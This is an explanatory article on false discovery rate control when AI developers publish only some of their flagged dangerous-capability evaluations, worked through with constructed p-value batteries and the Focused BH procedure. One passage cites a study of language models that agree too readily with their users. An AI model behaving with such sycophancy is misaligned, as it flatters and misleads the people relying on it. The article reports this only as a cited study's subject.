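# False discovery rate control when AI developers publish only some of their flagged dangerous-capability evaluations

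## Flagging dangerous capabilities with many tests at once

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work on a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended computer system. Many leading AI companies have committed to running such tests regularly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for model reports, also known as system cards, describes how these companies and some government AI safety institutes publish results in them. A developer usually runs several evaluations per model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists ten for biology and chemistry alone, two of which the company is retiring.

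Every test can give a false alarm, so a developer that runs more tests should expect more false alarms. The standard response in many sciences is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the standard procedure for doing this. The limit applies to the complete set of alarms. If a developer publishes only some of them, it is not obvious what the limit implies about the published ones.

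### From a score to a p-value

One of OpenAI's ten evaluations, for example, is TroubleshootingBench. Biologists with PhDs transcribed 52 laboratory protocols they had used and wrote three questions on each, 156 in all. Each question adds a realistic error to the protocol and describes the failed result, and the model has to find and correct the error. Twelve independent experts also answered questions from the set. OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44%.

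That could be real ability above the threshold, or it could be a lucky draw of questions. A statistical test starts from the null hypothesis, which for one evaluation is the statement that the model does not exceed the stated threshold. Here it means that, given an endless supply of such questions, the model would answer at most 36.4% of them correctly. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the model sat exactly at the threshold. With n questions, c correct answers and a threshold t, it is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

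$$p=\sum_{i=c}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,t^{i}(1-t)^{n-i}$$

Astra's score is about 76 correct answers out of 156, and with t = 0.364 the sum is about 0.001. A model exactly at the threshold would do at least this well about once in a thousand runs. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses the same sum to decide whether language models show any skill at a planning task, with the rate of random guessing in place of an expert's score. The p-value of 0.001 is only an illustration, because OpenAI compares the score with the threshold directly. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent draws and the threshold is exact, which is at best roughly true of real evaluations.

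A score below the threshold gives a large p-value. Astra scored 41.36% on ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about errors in published protocols. The threshold is 54%, so the same formula gives a p-value above 0.99. The p-value also depends on the number of questions, which is one reason McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report it. A model that answers 15 of 30 questions correctly scores slightly higher than Astra's 48.44%, but its p-value against the 36.4% threshold is still about 0.09.

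The threshold is a judgement, and changing it changes the hypothesis being tested. OpenAI and Anthropic both use SecureBio's virology test, on which human experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI sets its threshold at 31%, the estimated score of an 80th-percentile expert. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 treats any score at or above the expert average as notable. If a model's true success rate were 26%, the null hypothesis would be true under OpenAI's threshold but false under Anthropic's. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to fix such thresholds before the run. The p-value requires this, because its formula gives the right probability only if the score did not influence the threshold t.

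A testing procedure flags an evaluation when it rejects the null hypothesis that the model does not exceed the evaluation's threshold. The flag is a warning, and it is false if the null hypothesis is true. A missing flag does not show that the model is below the threshold, since a short test can easily produce a large p-value even when the model has the capability.

### Twenty tests, about one false flag

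The simplest procedure flags every evaluation with a p-value of 0.05 or less. If a null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value falls that low at most 5% of the time. Suppose a developer runs 20 evaluations and the model exceeds none of the thresholds. If each test has a 5% risk of a false flag, the expected number of false flags is 20 × 0.05 = 1.

How the evaluations are related does not affect that average, but it does affect the chance of at least one false flag. If the evaluations are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In general, by the bounds in the statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), it can range from 5%, if the false flags always occur together, to 100%, if no two ever do.

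The older approach to this problem limits the familywise error rate (FWER), the probability that a set of flags contains at least one false flag. The Bonferroni correction flags an evaluation only if its p-value is at most α/m, where α is the permitted error rate and m is the number of tests. The probabilities of a false flag on each test then add up to at most α, so the FWER is also at most α, however the tests depend on one another. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. Starting with the smallest p-value, it compares the kth smallest with α/(m − k + 1) and stops flagging at the first one above its cutoff. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI decision-support systems in healthcare before deployment, uses Holm's procedure to test a system against fixed thresholds.

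Limiting the FWER, the chance of even one false positive, makes real effects harder to detect, especially when there are many tests. Benjamini and Hochberg argued that researchers often don't need such strict protection. One of their examples is screening chemicals for drug development, where researchers want as many candidates as possible, provided that false leads don't take up too much of the follow-up work. Dangerous-capability evaluations resemble that case when a flag leads to closer study, such as a laboratory trial with human participants. They resemble it less when one flag is enough to delay a release or trigger expensive safeguards. Limiting the FWER then seems better, because a single false flag could cause all of the unnecessary delay or expense.

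Benjamini and Hochberg's alternative measures false flags as a share of all flags. This share is called the false discovery proportion (FDP), and it is defined as zero when there are no flags. Nobody can observe the FDP, because nobody knows which null hypotheses are true. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP over repetitions of the whole testing process, using the same procedure each time with new questions and new runs of the model.

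If every null hypothesis is true, any flag makes the FDP 100%, so the FDR equals the FWER. Otherwise the FDR is at most the FWER and can be far lower, which is why controlling the FDR instead gives more power to detect dangerous capabilities. The definition has to count the FDP as zero when nothing is flagged. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that no procedure could limit the average FDP over non-empty sets of flags alone, because when all the null hypotheses are true, that average is 100% for any rule that ever flags anything.

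### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on a constructed battery

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) needs only the p-values and a target rate q:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest with the limit kq/m, for every k from 1 to m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Flag the k evaluations with the smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, flag nothing.

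The running example is a hypothetical battery of 20 evaluations with invented p-values, five each in cyber, biology, chemistry and autonomy (the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction). The target is q = 0.10. There is no firm convention for choosing q, but Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *False Discovery Rate Control* describes 0.10 as a popular choice. The BH limit for the kth smallest p-value is then 0.10k/20, or 0.005k. The table gives the eleven smallest p-values, with the limits that Holm's procedure sets at α = 0.10 for comparison.

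| k | Domain | p-value | BH limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyber | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | cyber | 0.0004 | 0.010 | 0.0053 |
| 3 | biology | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.0056 |
| 4 | cyber | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.0059 |
| 5 | autonomy | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.0063 |
| 6 | biology | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.0067 |
| 7 | cyber | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.0071 |
| 8 | chemistry | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.0077 |
| 9 | biology | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.0083 |
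| 10 | autonomy | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.0091 |
| 11 | (any) | 0.09 | 0.055 | 0.0100 |

The remaining nine p-values are 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.40, 0.52, 0.61, 0.73, 0.84 and 0.95, all above 0.10, the highest BH limit. The largest k that qualifies is therefore 10, and BH flags a set R of ten evaluations, with four in cyber, three in biology, two in autonomy and one in chemistry. Bonferroni, with a limit of 0.10/20 = 0.005 for every evaluation, flags only the top four. Holm flags the same four, because the fifth p-value, 0.008, is above its Holm limit of 0.0063.

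BH finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is within its limit, while Holm's procedure stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. If the ninth p-value had been 0.046, just above its limit of 0.045, BH would still have flagged that evaluation, because the tenth p-value is within its limit and BH also flags every evaluation with a smaller p-value.

Benjamini and Hochberg also give a more intuitive reading of the rule. If a developer flags every p-value up to some cutoff, the expected number of false flags is at most m times the cutoff. Dividing that bound by the number of flags gives a rough estimate of the false share. BH chooses the cutoff that produces the most flags while keeping this estimate at or below q. In the battery, a cutoff of 0.05 gives at most one expected false flag among ten flags, or 10%. The naive 5% rule uses the same cutoff and flags the same ten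 evaluations, but BH's cutoff depends on the data and would have been stricter if the battery had fewer small p-values.

Published data show similar gaps between the methods. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) reexamines a trial of a drug for patients whose breast cancer had spread to the bones. The trial had 18 endpoints, and its investigators reported six p-values below 0.05 as significant without correction. At the 5% level, BH keeps four of the six and Bonferroni keeps two.

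### What the guarantee covers

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that if m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true and the test statistics are independent, BH keeps the FDR of the flagged set at or below (m₀/m)q. If 12 of the battery's 20 null hypotheses were true, this bound would be 0.6 × 0.10 = 6%. Since nobody knows m₀, the usable bound is q, or 10%.

The proof in *False Discovery Rate Control* is short enough to sketch. For a cutoff t, let r(t) be the number of p-values at or below t, counted as one if there are none, and let a(t) be how many of those belong to true nulls. BH uses the largest t for which mt/r(t) is at most q, and at that cutoff the ratio equals q, so r(t) = mt/q. The false discovery proportion is then

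$$\frac{a(t)}{r(t)}=\frac{q}{m}\cdot\frac{a(t)}{t}$$

For a cutoff t fixed in advance, each true null has probability t of producing a p-value at or below t, so a(t)/t averages m₀. BH's cutoff depends on the data, but a(t)/t still averages m₀ there by the optional stopping theorem, because a(t)/t is a martingale as t falls from 1 towards 0. That is, given everything seen so far, its expected value at any smaller t is its current value. The FDR is therefore m₀q/m. At BH's cutoff, r(t) counts all the flags and a(t) counts all the false ones, so this result applies to the complete flagged set.

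The theorem limits the expected proportion of false rejections, an average over the whole flagged set and over imagined repetitions, so it is easy to read too much into it. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a study of language models that agree too readily with their users, applied BH at q = 0.05 to 166 tests and rejected 77 null hypotheses. The theorem does not imply that about four of those 77 rejections are false, because the number of errors in a particular set can differ from the average. As the paper notes, it also does not identify which rejections are false.

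The FDR is an average, and a single outcome can be far from it. The lecture notes *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* consider an extreme case in which m hypotheses are all true and all the same hypothesis, so every p-value is identical. In a battery of 20 such evaluations with q = 0.10, BH flags all 20 in 10% of repetitions and none in the other 90%. The FDR is exactly 10%, as the theorem allows, but whenever BH flags anything, all 20 flags are false.

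The 10% limit applies to the flagged set as a whole, not to each flag. In the constructed battery, the flagged set includes both a cyber evaluation with a p-value of 0.0001 and an autonomy evaluation with a p-value of 0.048, though the evidence for the first is much stronger. The autonomy evaluation was flagged partly because other evaluations had low p-values. If the four flagged cyber evaluations had instead had p-values of 0.5 or higher and all other results had stayed the same, BH would have flagged only three evaluations, with p-values of 0.001, 0.008 and 0.012. It would not have flagged the chemistry result at 0.030, the biology result at 0.041 or the autonomy result at 0.048.

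### When evaluations depend on one another

Twenty tests on one model are unlikely to be independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the bound of (m₀/m)q also holds under a form of positive dependence called positive regression dependency on a subset (PRDS), where the subset is the evaluations whose null hypotheses are true. Under PRDS, a higher result on any evaluation in that subset never makes high results overall less likely. Formally, call a set D of possible lists of results increasing if raising any result in a list in D always gives another list in D. PRDS requires that, for every increasing D and every true null i, P(X ∈ D | Xᵢ = x) never falls as x rises, where X is the full list of test statistics.

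Test statistics with a joint normal distribution meet the condition if each true null's statistic has a correlation of zero or more with every other statistic in the battery. Comparisons of many treatments with one shared control group also meet it in standard cases, because an unusually poor control group makes every treatment look better.

The dependence that matters here is between the random errors in the evaluations' results, which vary from one repetition to the next while the model's true success rates stay fixed. Evaluations that share questions, prompts or an automated grader will tend to err in the same direction. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* defends its use of BH on similar grounds, arguing that positive dependence is the plausible case because tests within a run share items and a starting model. Negative dependence is also possible, for example if testers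 divide a fixed budget of attempts haphazardly between two evaluations, so that more attempts for one leave fewer for the other.

How much the condition matters in practice is debatable. In his chapter, Efron judges that even positive regression dependence is unlikely to hold in real data. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, agrees that PRDS is restrictive but stresses that it is sufficient, not necessary. BH appears to work for many important distributions that violate PRDS, and the proof needs only a much weaker condition on a single expected value. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a battery that fails PRDS, but BH may still control the false discovery rate there.

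Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that running BH with q divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the tests. For 20 evaluations that sum is about 3.6, so a target of 10% becomes about 2.8%, and the limit for the kth p-value falls from 0.005k to about 0.0014k. The constructed battery then yields four flags, the same four as Bonferroni and Holm. The other six flags from ordinary BH rely on the assumption that the noise in the 20 evaluations is independent or positively related, or at least not related in a way that invalidates BH's guarantee.

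Suppose the developer accepts this and runs BH at 10%, which gives the ten flags in the table, but publishes only some of them. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that details of a dangerous-capability evaluation can help malicious users, so the developer may have good reason to withhold some flags. It may also prefer some flags to others for reasons of its own. Either way, the reader of the system card sees a published set U, drawn from a flagged set R whose false discovery rate is at most 10%. What can that reader infer about the share of false flags in U?

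## Why the guarantee does not carry over to a chosen subset

The reader can infer very little about the published set U without knowing how the developer chose it. Suppose that nine of the ten flags in the constructed battery are true and only the chemistry flag, with a p-value of 0.030, is false. Even with the same model, p-values and false flag, the FDP, the share of published flags that are false, depends on which flags the developer publishes. It is 1/10 for all ten flags, 1/4 for the strongest flag in each of the four domains, 1 for a report on chemistry alone, and 0 for everything except chemistry.

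There is a limit to how far the proportion can rise. A subset cannot contain more false flags than the whole set, so

$$\mathrm{FDP}(U)\le \mathrm{FDP}(R)\cdot\frac{|R|}{|U|}$$

A developer that always publishes at least half of its flags therefore has an FDR of at most 2q, or 20%, in what it publishes. This bound requires the developer to publish that share in every repetition of the testing process, but the reader sees only one repetition. For a developer that publishes one flag in ten, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

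These are proportions in a single outcome, and BH only limits an average. Two more constructed batteries show that the average proportion of false flags among those published need not stay below 10% either, even if a developer follows the same publication rule in every repetition. Each battery has 20 evaluations, a target of q = 0.10, and ten true null hypotheses whose p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. BH's theorem then applies in full, and the FDR of the complete flagged set is exactly (10/20) × 0.10, or 5%.

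### Leaving out the obvious flags

Suppose the model far exceeds ten of the thresholds, so that those p-values are practically zero, and exceeds none of the other ten. The developer leaves the ten obvious flags out of its report because the previous model already had these capabilities, and publishes any other flags BH raises.

Everything else that BH flags is a false discovery. The FDP of the published set is therefore 1 if BH flags at least one true null and 0 otherwise, so its FDR is the probability that BH flags any true null. The ten obvious results rank first, so the smallest p-value among the true nulls ranks eleventh, where the BH limit is 11 × 0.005 = 0.055. The probability that at least one of ten uniform p-values is at or below this limit is 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43.2%.

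BH also makes a false flag in the rare cases where the eleventh p-value misses its limit but a later one meets its own. To include these, one can use a standard result on n independent uniform p-values. The probability that the jth smallest exceeds a + jb for every j from 1 to n is (1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹(1 − a − nb), as long as a + nb is at most 1. With a = 0.05, b = 0.005 and n = 10, the FDR of the published set is

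$$1-0.90\times 0.95^{9}\approx 0.433$$

So the same run of BH has an FDR of 5% for all the flags and 43% for the published ones. When BH makes a false flag here, it usually makes one among eleven flags or two among twelve, a false share of 9% or 17%. Averaged with the 57% of repetitions that have no false flag, this comes to 5%. BH can use a cutoff as lenient as 0.055 only because ten true flags dilute the occasional false one, and the developer removes those ten flags while keeping the same cutoff.

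The problem gets worse with more evaluations. If the model again obviously exceeds half of the thresholds and none of the others, the same formula gives 66% for 40 evaluations and 93% for 100, while the FDR of the complete flagged set stays at 5%.

If the developer knows before the run which evaluations it will leave out, it can easily fix the problem by removing them from the battery first and applying BH only to the remaining ten. The limit for the kth smallest p-value is then 0.10k/10 = 0.01k, so a single flag needs a p-value of 0.01 or less. The FDR of the published set is 10%, the target.

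To keep the guarantee, the developer must leave the omitted evaluations out of BH and choose them without looking at the new results. Announcing the omissions in advance but running BH on all 20 evaluations is not enough, because the 43% figure already applies to a fixed list of omissions. If the developer dropped the ten largest p-values after seeing them and ran BH on the rest, it would double the limits for the results it kept. If all 20 null hypotheses were true, the chance of a false flag would then rise from 10% to nearly 20%. Some publication rules, such as publishing the strongest flag in each domain, depend on the results by design, so the developer cannot replace them with a list drawn up in advance. Focused BH, a version of BH that takes the publication rule as an input, is designed for such rules.

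A developer could also exploit the dilution deliberately. It could take ten evaluations whose thresholds the model does not exceed, add ten whose thresholds the model is certain to exceed, run BH on all 20, and then report only on the original ten. The padding raises the chance of a published false flag from 10% to 43%. Statisticians have long known about the general problem. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, credit Finner and Roters with showing in 2001 how researchers can "cheat with FDR", intentionally or not. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, cite the same work for the finding that selecting a subset of the flags can push the FDR above its target, and they also cite a practical example from Marenne and colleagues (2009).

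The error can arise even if the developer withholds nothing. Suppose the ten obvious flags are the five cyber and five autonomy evaluations, the developer publishes every flag, and a biosecurity specialist reads only the biology and chemistry chapters. The FDR of the flags in those chapters is 43%, just as if the developer had published only those flags. Xu and colleagues describe a similar problem in brain imaging. Researchers test thousands of small volumes of the brain, and the flagged ones often form clusters in separate areas. An FDR for the whole brain is not very informative because the researchers interpret results cluster by cluster.

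### Publishing only the strongest flag

A developer can often reduce the risk of publishing a mistaken flag by publishing only the one with the strongest evidence, but this does not guarantee that the false discovery rate stays below the target level.

Suppose the model exceeds ten thresholds and all ten of those evaluations have a p-value of 0.04. The other ten null hypotheses are true, as before. BH flags all ten true effects in every repetition, because the tenth smallest p-value is never above 0.04 and its limit is 0.05. The developer publishes only the flag with the smallest p-value. That flag is false whenever at least one of the ten true nulls has a p-value below 0.04, so the FDR of the published set is

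$$1-0.96^{10}\approx 0.34$$

Ten identical p-values are artificial, but short evaluations can produce something close to this. If an evaluation has four long tasks and the threshold is a 45% success rate, its p-value can't be lower than 0.45⁴, or about 0.04, even if the model completes all four. An evaluation with hundreds of questions has no such minimum in practice, so a lucky run on one can easily produce the smallest p-value in the battery. If the true effects were strong and the evaluations were long enough to show it, the smallest p-value would nearly always belong to a true flag. The reader of a system card that reports one flag doesn't know which situation applies.

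Xu and colleagues, citing work by Katsevich and Ramdas, note that keeping only the s smallest p-values from the set BH flags compromises the guarantee if the researcher chooses s after seeing the data. In the example above, the guarantee failed even though the developer fixed s at one in advance.

Reporting only the strongest result requires a stricter cutoff. Goeman and Solari (2024), in *On selection and conditioning in multiple testing and selective inference*, give the one for n independent p-values:

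$$1-(1-\alpha)^{1/n}$$

For n = 20 and α = 0.10, this is about 0.0053, roughly a tenth of the cutoff BH applies in this example. A result with a p-value of 0.04 would not pass, and a true null would pass in about 5% of repetitions. The strongest flag in the running example, a cyber evaluation with a p-value of 0.0001, passes easily.

A reader might want a stronger guarantee, a limit on the error rate among only those repetitions in which the published evaluation had the smallest p-value. Goeman and Solari show that no cutoff on the smallest p-value can provide this. In their counterexample, the first of two evaluations has a true null hypothesis, and the second has a real effect and a p-value that is always below the cutoff. The first evaluation can have the smaller p-value only if that p-value is also below the cutoff, so it is falsely flagged every time this happens.

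One solution, which Goeman and Solari attribute to Reid and colleagues, is to divide the smallest p-value by the second smallest and compare the ratio with α. In the running example, the ratio is 0.0001/0.0004 = 0.25, which is above the α of 0.10, so even the strongest cyber flag would fail. The test is demanding because a strong second result raises the ratio. In simulations with 100 hypotheses, Goeman and Solari found that the test lost power as the number of real effects grew, while the three alternatives they tried gained power.

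### Selection for good scientific reasons

Researchers often drop flags to make their results easier to interpret. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov, 2020) discusses studies that test whether a genetic marker is linked to any of the roughly 20,000 codes in the International Classification of Diseases. The codes form a tree, with specific diagnoses below general ones. For example, ankylosing spondylitis sits below spondylopathies, the general term for disorders of the vertebrae. If a study flags both, the general flag adds little, so a common filter keeps only the flags that have no other flag below them.

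In their toy example, the testing procedure flags six nodes of a tree, one of them falsely. The filter keeps only the three flagged nodes that have no flagged node below them. The false one is among these three, so the false discovery proportion rises from 1/6 to 1/3.

The filter selects flags by how specific they are, not by the strength of their evidence, and this inflates the error because more specific flags tend to be false more often. If a marker has no link to any disorder of the vertebrae, then it has no link to ankylosing spondylitis either. Whenever the null hypothesis for a general code is true, the null hypotheses for all the codes below it are also true, so true nulls are more common lower down the tree. A developer would run the same risk if it flagged both a general hacking evaluation and a narrower one on a single type of software flaw, then published only the narrower result.

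Researchers also commonly select flags by other properties that may be related to whether the flags are true. Biologists often discard flagged results with small estimated effects, and Xu and colleagues say that doing this naively may compromise FDR control. Goeman and Solari observe that researchers often report only their most striking, interesting or surprising findings. Preferring surprising flags seems especially risky, because a flag is surprising when people had reason to think that the model lacked the capability. If their reasons were sound, many of the null hypotheses behind such flags are true. Leaving out the obvious flags, as the developer did above, is an extreme version of the same preference.

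### Free choice requires familywise error control

A developer could avoid the problem by using a testing procedure whose guarantee holds for every subset of the flags. Readers would then not need to know the publication rule. Such procedures exist, but they have to meet the stricter standard that BH was designed to relax.

Goeman, de Heide and Solari (2025), in *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control*, define a guarantee that covers a whole collection 𝒞 of sets at once. Let N be the set of evaluations whose null hypotheses are true. The collection has simultaneous FDR control at level q if, whatever the truth about the model,

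$$\mathrm{E}\left[\max_{U\in\mathcal{C}}\frac{|U\cap N|}{\max(|U|,1)}\right]\le q$$

The fraction is the FDP of U, and the maximum is the highest FDP of any set in the collection in each repetition. The collection may depend on the data, as it does when it consists of subsets of the flagged set. Xu and colleagues prove that the expected value of this maximum equals the highest FDR that any rule for choosing one set from the collection can produce, including rules that use all the data. Simultaneous control is therefore equivalent to controlling the FDR however the set is chosen after seeing the results.

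Now suppose that 𝒞 contains every subset of the flagged set R. Xu and colleagues attribute the following result to Finner and Roters: *if the FDR is at most q simultaneously for every subset of R, then the FWER of R is also at most q.*

The proof needs only the subsets that contain a single flag. The FDP of such a set is 1 if its flag is false and 0 if its flag is true. If R contains at least one false flag, then the subset consisting of that flag alone has an FDP of 1, so the maximum over all subsets is 1. If R contains no false flag, then every subset has an FDP of 0, and so does the maximum. The expected value of the maximum is therefore the probability that R contains at least one false flag:

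$$\mathrm{E}\left[\max_{U\subseteq R}\mathrm{FDP}(U)\right]=P(R\cap N\neq\emptyset)$$

The right-hand side is the FWER of R, so the left-hand side is at most q exactly when the FWER is. Controlling the FWER at q is therefore enough to allow a free choice among all subsets.

Xu and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the collection need not contain every subset of R. For any procedure with simultaneous FDR control, the list of all evaluations that it would allow a developer to publish alone has an FWER of at most q. A developer that wants the option to publish any one of its flags alone therefore has to control the FWER for all of them.

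A developer can follow the worst possible rule, which publishes a false flag whenever there is one, without knowing which flags are false. The guarantee has to hold whatever the truth is, including when the true nulls happen to be exactly the evaluations that the developer prefers to publish. The developer that left out its ten obvious flags did not know whether the others were true, but it published a false flag every time BH made one. Its 43% is therefore the FWER of BH in that battery and the highest rate that any rule could produce there.

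The theorem applies only when the developer can choose freely among all subsets. A developer may accept a guarantee that covers only some subsets, and methods based on e-values, an alternative to p-values, can sometimes provide one without controlling the FWER across all flags.

### When the guarantee does survive

If the developer uses a procedure that controls the FWER, it can drop any flags it likes without losing that control. A subset of R can contain a false flag only if R does, so the chance of a false flag in the published set is at most the chance of one in R. Goeman and Solari describe this as a limited form of flexibility, because a researcher may drop flags but not add new ones.

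Controlling the FWER leaves fewer flags. In the running example, Holm's procedure keeps only four of BH's ten. Katsevich and colleagues consider FWER control too strict for many modern studies with large numbers of tests. For a battery of 20 evaluations, losing some flags may be more acceptable, especially if a single false flag would have serious consequences.

Readers can get this protection themselves if a system card states the p-value of each published flag and the number of evaluations in the full battery. They can then apply the Bonferroni limit, which is 0.005 in the running example. The chance that any false flag meets this limit is at most 10%, however the developer chose what to publish. If the developer published only its three biology flags, with p-values of 0.001, 0.012 and 0.041, only the first would meet the limit.

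BH's guarantee still holds for any published subset if all the null hypotheses are true, because its FDR then equals its FWER, the chance of making any false flag. A developer can publish only flags that BH has made, so the chance of a false flag in the published set is also at most q. Benjamini and Hochberg call controlling the FWER when all the nulls are true weak control.

Readers of a selective report can still draw a limited conclusion from the guarantee. If the model exceeded none of the 20 thresholds, the developer would have a flag to publish at most 10% of the time, provided that the evaluations are independent or suitably positively dependent. Any published flag is therefore some evidence that the model exceeds at least one threshold in the battery, though not necessarily the one the developer chose to report. In the example with ten obvious capabilities, the model exceeded half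 of the thresholds, yet every flag the developer published was false.

Choosing flags at random also preserves the guarantee. Suppose the developer publishes s of its flags, with every group of s equally likely to be drawn, or all of them if there are fewer than s. The expected proportion of false flags among those published is then FDP(R), the same as in the complete flagged set. Averaged over repetitions, this is the FDR of the complete set, which is at most q. However, the proportion in a single draw can differ widely from FDP(R). If one flag in ten is false and the developer publishes one at random, there is a 10% chance that the only published flag is false.

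For the guarantee to carry over, the developer must choose which flags to publish at random, and ignoring the p-values is not enough. A developer that always publishes only its chemistry flags ignores the p-values, but if the model exceeds none of the chemistry thresholds, every flag it publishes is false. Random selection is also of little use to a developer that withholds flags because their details could help malicious users, since it needs to withhold those particular flags.

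### Selection that favours true flags

Selection can also lower the error when a developer uses evidence beyond the p-values. It can repeat a flagged evaluation with new questions, or have experts read the transcripts, and withhold the flag if these checks don't support the result. If the checks are reliable, they remove more false flags than true ones. Withholding only the chemistry flag in the running example would reduce the FDP from 1/10 to 0.

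A reader can't tell from the published flags alone whether selection has raised the false discovery rate (FDR). Suppose two developers get the same ten flags and both publish only the three in biology. One repeated all ten evaluations, and only the biology results held up. The other left out its cyber results because it considered them already known, its autonomy results because it thought they were too weak, and its chemistry results to keep the report short. Their published flags and p-values are identical, but the first developer's selection rule may have a much lower FDR than the second's. The FDR depends on what each developer would have published if the results had been different, which a reader can't learn from a single report unless it describes the rule.

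Even an honest description of how a developer chose its results may not tell the reader whether the selection raised the FDR. Publishing only the strongest result favours true flags in a battery with strong effects and long evaluations. In the battery where every true effect had a p-value of 0.04, the same rule raised the FDR from 5% to 34%. To know which case applies, the reader would need to know how many of the null hypotheses are true and how strong the real effects are, which the developer doesn't know either.

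## Focused BH: declaring the publication rule in advance

A developer can spare readers this guesswork by fixing the publication rule before running the evaluations and making the test strict enough to account for that rule. Katsevich and colleagues propose a procedure called Focused BH that does this and limits the FDR among the flags published under the rule.

### The algorithm

A filter is a function that takes a flagged set R and the list of p-values p, and returns the subset to publish:

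$$\mathfrak{F}:(R,p)\mapsto U,\qquad U\subseteq R$$

Some filters use the p-values, such as "publish the strongest flag in each domain". Others depend only on which evaluations are in R, such as "leave out everything in cyber", and Katsevich and colleagues call these fixed filters. Either way, the filter must give an answer for any flagged set, because Focused BH applies it many times:

1. For each observed p-value t, let R(t) be the evaluations with p-values at or below t.
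2. Apply the filter to R(t) and count the flags that remain, |U(t)|.
3. Estimate the false discovery proportion of those flags as mt/|U(t)|.
4. Find the largest t whose estimate is at most q, and publish the flags that the filter leaves at that cutoff. If no t qualifies, publish nothing.

With a filter that removes nothing, this is ordinary BH, whose estimate is mt/|R(t)|. Focused BH changes only the denominator.

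The numerator stays at mt because mt is an upper bound on the expected number of false flags at cutoff t before filtering, and filtering cannot add any. Shrinking the numerator in proportion to the flags removed would bring back BH's estimate, since multiplying mt by |U(t)|/|R(t)| and then dividing by |U(t)| gives mt/|R(t)|. That estimate is right only if the filter removes false flags as readily as true ones. The developer that left out its ten obvious flags removed ten true flags and no false ones. Nobody can tell from the data whether a filter removes true flags more readily than false ones, so Focused BH assumes that every false flag survives.

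Focused BH is at least as strict as BH. Since |U(t)| is never larger than |R(t)|, the Focused BH estimate is never lower than BH's, so its cutoff is never higher.

This repairs both earlier failures. In the battery with ten obvious flags, the omitted flags no longer count in the denominator. The kth smallest of the other p-values must be at most 0.005k, and the FDR of the published set falls from 43% to 5%. In the battery where the developer publishes only the smallest p-value, |U(t)| is always 1, so the cutoff becomes the Bonferroni limit of 0.005 and the FDR falls from 34% to about 5%.

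### One flag per domain

In the running example, suppose the developer declares that it will publish only the strongest flag in each domain. The number of flags left after filtering then equals the number of domains with at least one flag.

| Cutoff t | Domain of the added flag | Flags | Domains with a flag | BH estimate | Focused BH estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | cyber | 1 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
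| 0.0004 | cyber | 2 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | biology | 3 | 2 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| 0.003 | cyber | 4 | 2 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| 0.008 | autonomy | 5 | 3 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| 0.012 | biology | 6 | 3 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| 0.021 | cyber | 7 | 3 | 0.060 | 0.140 |
| 0.030 | chemistry | 8 | 4 | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| 0.041 | biology | 9 | 4 | 0.091 | 0.205 |
| 0.048 | autonomy | 10 | 4 | 0.096 | 0.240 |

If the developer ran BH and then applied the filter, it would publish four flags, one per domain. Focused BH drops the chemistry flag. It stops at t = 0.012, where the estimate is 0.08, and the next candidate, 0.021, gives 0.14. Six evaluations have p-values of 0.012 or less, and after filtering the developer publishes three of them: cyber at 0.0001, biology at 0.001 and autonomy at 0.008.

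With this filter, Focused BH could not have kept the chemistry flag, whatever the other results were. Every p-value in a published set of u flags must be at most qu/m. There are only four domains, so this cutoff can never exceed 4 × 0.005 = 0.02, and the chemistry p-value is 0.030. In general, the fewer flags a rule publishes, the closer Focused BH comes to Bonferroni.

Readers can use the same limit as a partial check if the report gives q, m and the p-values. A report with all four flags would fail, because the chemistry p-value exceeds 0.02. Passing the check doesn't prove that the developer declared its rule beforehand.

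The developer also has to fix q in advance. The chemistry flag would qualify at q = 0.15, since its estimate is exactly 0.15, and a developer that wanted to publish it might be tempted to choose that level after seeing the results. *Discovery-Targeted False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) shows by counterexample that BH can fail to control the FDR when researchers choose the level from the same data they test.

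### Why the guarantee holds

The main theorem depends on whether the filter is monotonic. Suppose one set of results has p-values p¹ and another has p-values p², with every p-value in p¹ at or below its counterpart in p². Suppose also that the flagged set R¹ contains all of R². The filter is monotonic if this always implies

$$|\mathfrak{F}(R^1,p^1)|\ge|\mathfrak{F}(R^2,p^2)|$$

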